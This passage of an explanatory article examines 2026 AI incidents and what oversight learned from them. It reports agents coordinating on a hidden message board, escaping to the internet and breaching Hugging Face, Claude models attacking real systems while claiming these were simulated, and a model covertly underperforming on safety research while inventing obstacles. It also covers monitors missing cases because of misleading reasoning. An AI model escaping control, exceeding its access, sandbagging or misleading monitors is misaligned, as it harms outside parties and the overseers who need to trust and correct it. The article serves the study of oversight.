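| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using a message board, but advised that the run did not have to stop |
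| 4–5 July | The agents' activity brought down an internal service, and staff found that someone had gained administrator access to it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests after fixing the flaw |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack |
| 19–20 July | A new alarm led OpenAI to discover its own agents' involvement |

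Two weeks before the breach, the June alarm led staff to agents using a message board in an earlier run of the same test. Staff understood part of what was happening but didn't foresee the breach. On 6 July they erased that board by replacing the service that hosted it, but agents in the new runs soon set up another and coordinated the attack there. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the messages' significance at the time.

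Training had also produced warnings. When OpenAI later searched old chains of thought, it found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks during a training run that contributed to the research model. Serious cases of unauthorised communication had also become more common. OpenAI had mostly monitored chains of thought in its staff's everyday programming, and much less in research tests, so anyone who could act on this readable evidence was unlikely to see it.

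### A replay and a live alarm

OpenAI's monitors for misbehaviour were not running during the July tests, according to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site. In October the company ran the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today reports that, in the replay, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given staff time to intervene, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

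A replay is an easier test than live monitoring. OpenAI expanded the system after studying this incident, so it knew what the monitors had to find, and the recorded agents could not adapt to the monitors. The replay also cannot show how staff would have responded. In June they received a real alarm, identified its source and let the run continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. Diario TI notes that nobody outside the company has published a check of the replay.

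The length of the warning also depends on which event counts as the escape. In OpenAI's timeline, agents reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July and first obtained internal data from Hugging Face about 76 hours later. A figure of just over 30 hours would fit better with another escape, on the night of 9 July.

A live case in September is better evidence because nobody had selected the event for the monitors. During training, a model reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alarm three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. This one success isn't enough to estimate how many escapes the monitors miss.

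### Why Anthropic changed its mind about motive

On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents, found among 141,006 test runs, in which a Claude model broke into real systems during a hacking exercise. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Claude often wrote that its surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic concluded that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise.

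In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and withdrew that conclusion. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't.

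To test whether Mythos 5 was attacking because of its stated belief that the targets were simulated, Anthropic restarted the model from points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. If the belief mattered, clearer signs of a real system should have made the model attack less. They made it acknowledge more often that it might do harm, but they made no meaningful difference to its attacks unless the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of evidence without the preceding context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic judged that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. Studies of its internal activity gave weak evidence that it was less sure than it claimed.

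The same method supported the written reasoning of another model, Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so its assumption seems to have influenced what it did.

A third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real. When Anthropic reran the episode, the model carried on attacking in most attempts. The original transcript alone makes the model look fairly safe, because a single transcript can explain what a model did on one occasion without showing what it would usually do.

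Misleading reasoning can also cause a monitor to miss an incident. Anthropic tested new monitors that review chains of thought after the event. They caught the other cases but would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors designed to block actions in real time reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

### Records that nobody had read

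The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until about seven months later, in August, because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Anthropic found no other case as serious.

Anthropic described more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026), the police called the two-month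 delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anyone can see, without special tools or superhuman knowledge, that an AI system shouldn't send false information to the police. The delay came from a lack of attention, and more readable reasoning would have shortened it only if a person or a monitor had looked. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

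### Explaining afterwards and predicting beforehand

Investigators know that something went wrong, roughly when it happened and which transcripts to read. They can spend weeks studying a few hours of activity. Someone deciding whether to approve a model for release has none of these advantages. The incidents of 2026 offer much less evidence that people can predict such behaviour than that they can understand it afterwards.

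Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of misconduct this serious. The company had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) similarly reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access while it built new tests.

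Once investigators understand an incident, they can make some predictions about similar situations. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. But the newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was correct, so the result may be weak evidence of what they would do on the real internet.

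OpenAI's data support a broader forecast, that persistent agents with impossible tasks are more likely to cause trouble. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22 percent of OpenAI's 898 tasks but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. An overseer could therefore fix or remove the impossible tasks without being able to foresee an attack on Hugging Face.

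### Poor work and missing reports

The attack on Hugging Face damaged another company, which noticed and announced it. Poor work on a research task doesn't alert anyone in this way. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items under the safety description and about 16 percent under the other. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did essentially equally well under both.

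Investigators probably could not have settled the matter from a single transcript, because Astra also failed most of the items in the other group. Comparing the two groups revealed the difference, which OpenAI's monitors mostly missed. This fits the earlier finding that Astra's reasoning is less revealing than its predecessor's. OpenAI linked the worse work to the model's ethical doubts and found that the gap had grown during reinforcement learning, but did not find the exact cause. It accepts that Astra arguably should have openly refused many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The researchers would then also have known that they needed to find another way to do the work.

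OpenAI could study this behaviour because staff had noticed something odd. If a model hides its conduct well enough, nobody reports it, so published cases make misconduct look more legible than it is. Suppose models misbehave 100 times, leaving clear evidence in 60 cases and concealing the other 40. If overseers discover and report 50 of the clear cases and two of the concealed ones, about 96 percent of the reports will describe conduct that left clear evidence, although only 60 percent of the misconduct did.

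Companies have not yet fully counted even the conduct they can detect. In *What Also Happened*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that it has notified dozens of outside organisations about past incidents and is still reviewing others.

Overseers can reduce the bias by also examining records that looked harmless. According to Diario TI, the first stage of OpenAI's monitoring uses probes of internal activity, and the company sends a random 5 percent of the traffic they do not flag to a second monitor. If that monitor found three violations in the sample, OpenAI could estimate that the probes had missed about 60 in total:

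3 ÷ 0.05 = 60

The estimate includes only violations that the second monitor can recognise. Reasoning like that of Mythos 5, which led a monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake, could cause the second monitor to miss violations too. Matched tasks avoid this weakness because they measure the quality of the work and do not depend on what the model writes. But researchers first have to guess which difference between tasks might matter, and those at OpenAI had a clue only because Astra's behaviour had already looked suspicious.
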